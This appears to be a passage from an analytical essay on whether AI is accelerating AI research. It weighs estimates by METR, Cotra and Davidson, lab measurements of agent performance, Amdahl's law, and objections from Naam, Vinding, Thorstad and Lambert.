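If METR is right about the cause, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the speed-up from the doubling in total progress. If software and extra training compute had each contributed one unit of progress a year, and compute still contributed one, software would have to contribute three to raise the total from two to four. Because AI's share is uncertain, Cotra estimates that software progress increased two- to threefold. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour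 must have grown four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about tenfold.

Anthropic's employees informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, which agrees well with Cotra's estimate. But she gets her estimate by squaring an uncertain number. If software progress had risen by only 50%, the same method would give a 2.25-fold gain before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find.

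Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the strongest theories of a compute bottleneck must be wrong, because progress doubled when labour surged, even though computing power grew no faster than before. By Cotra's arithmetic, the result does count against the harsher model above, since software progress tripled and that model allows it to double at most. At the bottom of METR's interval, however, software progress would only have doubled, and if Tadepalli is right about experiments, the computing power used for them did surge. Davidson still thinks a bottleneck could appear later. He greatly changed his forecast of when AI will automate AI research, but only moderately changed his estimate of the chance that progress will then keep accelerating.

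### What the agents can and cannot do

In *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026 by Anthropic's research institute, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's systems as of May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a survey that March, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that AI made them four times as productive, which Favaro and Clark also thought somewhat too high.

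Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from the eightfold increase that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. A controlled trial could settle such disputes, but METR (2026) had trouble running one that compared how fast programmers worked with and without AI. By February, many programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who took part probably gained less from it than those who refused, so the trial gave only very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up.

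Anthropic also has each new model try to make the same small AI training program run faster without changing its results. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These figures show how good AI has become at a research task with a fixed goal and an automatic score. The starting program left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs did not necessarily become 52 times faster.

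Choosing what to try is harder for AI systems. Anthropic's researchers took 129 moments from real work when a colleague had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the models' answers with the colleague's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's answer better 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, it rated the models' answers better only about 20 per cent of the time.

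Neither set is representative of ordinary research. If the two rates applied to all decisions, Mythos Preview would beat the researchers more than half the time only if they went wrong in more than two thirds of cases. At that stage, the model was better at avoiding the researchers' mistakes than at matching their good judgement.

AI agents did better than people in a complete research project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two people closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

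OpenAI's figures show a similar division between routine work and judgement. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day that a person worked, but very little of their output was high-level planning. Somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

In November, OpenAI reported on tasks that agents had finished without help, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the main results. Agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming jobs on the software that runs finished models. Researchers choose which jobs to give agents, so the success rate could change even if the agents did not. As agents improve,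 people tend to give them harder work, which would make progress look slower than it is.

Favaro and Clark found that large gaps remained wherever Claude had to choose goals, in both engineering and research. They thought people were still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Judging results correctly matters for a feedback loop because a system that cannot recognise a better result may build on a worse one.

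Partial automation has already moved the bottleneck. Favaro and Clark report that Claude was writing so much of Anthropic's code that staff ran short of time to review it. The general rule, known in computer science as Amdahl's law, is that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

### The argument from history

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam drew the opposite lesson from such loops in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014). Chip companies already use thousands of clever people and powerful computers to design better computers, and this has produced steady progress but no explosion. The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a related argument in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016). He holds that the ability to build better machines belongs to the whole economy rather than to any single mind, and that machines have long contributed to it,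 so AI continues an old process.

The premise that machines have long improved machines is true. Maudslay's lathes cut screws for better lathes, and nobody could lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip without software running on earlier chips.

No explosion followed, if an explosion means growth with ever shorter doubling times. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, a two-millionfold increase. This was far faster than the growth of the nineteenth-century British economy, but the doubling time hardly changed. If better computers had been as useful to chip designers as extra colleagues, each doubling should have come sooner than the last.

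This argument is weakest where it assumes that the AI loop is like the earlier ones. In those loops, people did the work that machines could not, and the number of people grew slowly. Most of Britain's extra coal came from extra miners, and skilled workers still had to scrape Whitworth's plates by hand. In chip research, Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

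Amdahl's law explains why a history of steady growth under partial automation could mislead. If machines do 90 per cent of the work instantly, the remaining work done by people limits the speed-up to tenfold. At 99 per cent the limit is a hundredfold, and at 100 per cent people no longer set a limit. Growth could therefore stay steady through a century of partial automation, and automating the last few per cent could then speed up the work much more than all the earlier automation did.

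But this reply shows only that people were one bottleneck. The self-exciting dynamo had no people in its loop, but its current still stopped growing once the iron saturated or the engine reached its limit. Removing people from AI research would still leave it limited by chips, electricity and the time experiments take. Naam and Vinding could reasonably expect one of these to keep progress to a modest pace.

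The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute, since its defenders can always point to some remaining human task when no explosion arrives. It is more useful as a prediction that, if people are the main bottleneck, progress should speed up noticeably as their share of the work shrinks, well before it reaches zero. METR's result fits this prediction, but a late gain from reasoning training would look much the same.

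### Thorstad's and Lambert's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that rapid and sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, which he thinks its supporters have not supplied. Good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks slow a process even when most of its parts improve, and growth must eventually meet physical limits. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in what computers can do.

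Thorstad's best evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, the growing research effort behind better chips, supports acceleration. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of research input therefore came with roughly five doublings of output, far above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. Davidson and colleagues report a similar ratio for computing power per dollar. Ideas did get harder to find, but slowly enough that progress could have accelerated if chips had done the research. The ratio for labour alone would be lower, because chip companies also spent more on laboratories and equipment.

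Thorstad's other objections vary in strength. His claim about linear gains depends on the scale of measurement, as it did for chess ratings. As for physical limits, the estimates in the previous section leave room for many doublings before AI reaches them. His point about bottlenecks is much harder to answer, since even Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration. On the burden of proof, a measured doubling of the pace at one company is better evidence than anything available when Thorstad wrote, but it is still far from a sustained acceleration, which would require the pace to double repeatedly.

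In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts much of the evidence for the feedback loop and expects models to become central to their own development, but he thinks friction will prevent runaway improvement. He argues that AI is best at narrow tasks with clear scores and that adding more agents brings more repetition. Companies also have to divide limited chips and attention among competing projects.

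Such losses can stop the acceleration if they take up a growing share of research effort as it scales up. If organisational friction wastes a third of research effort at every scale, each doubling takes 50 per cent longer than it otherwise would, but still takes less time than the one before. Repetition is more serious because it wastes a larger share of effort as the number of agents rises. If agents duplicate one another's work more than people do, so that each doubling of their number counts as only 80 per cent of a doubling, the central estimate falls from 1.2 to 0.96 and the loop slows down instead of speeding up.

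Nobody has published a good measurement of how much additional agents repeat one another's work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, proposes regular figures on how much AI research is done by AI and how companies divide their computing power. These figures would help separate the effects of more agents from those of more chips. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, even if Lambert is right that the loop will not run away.
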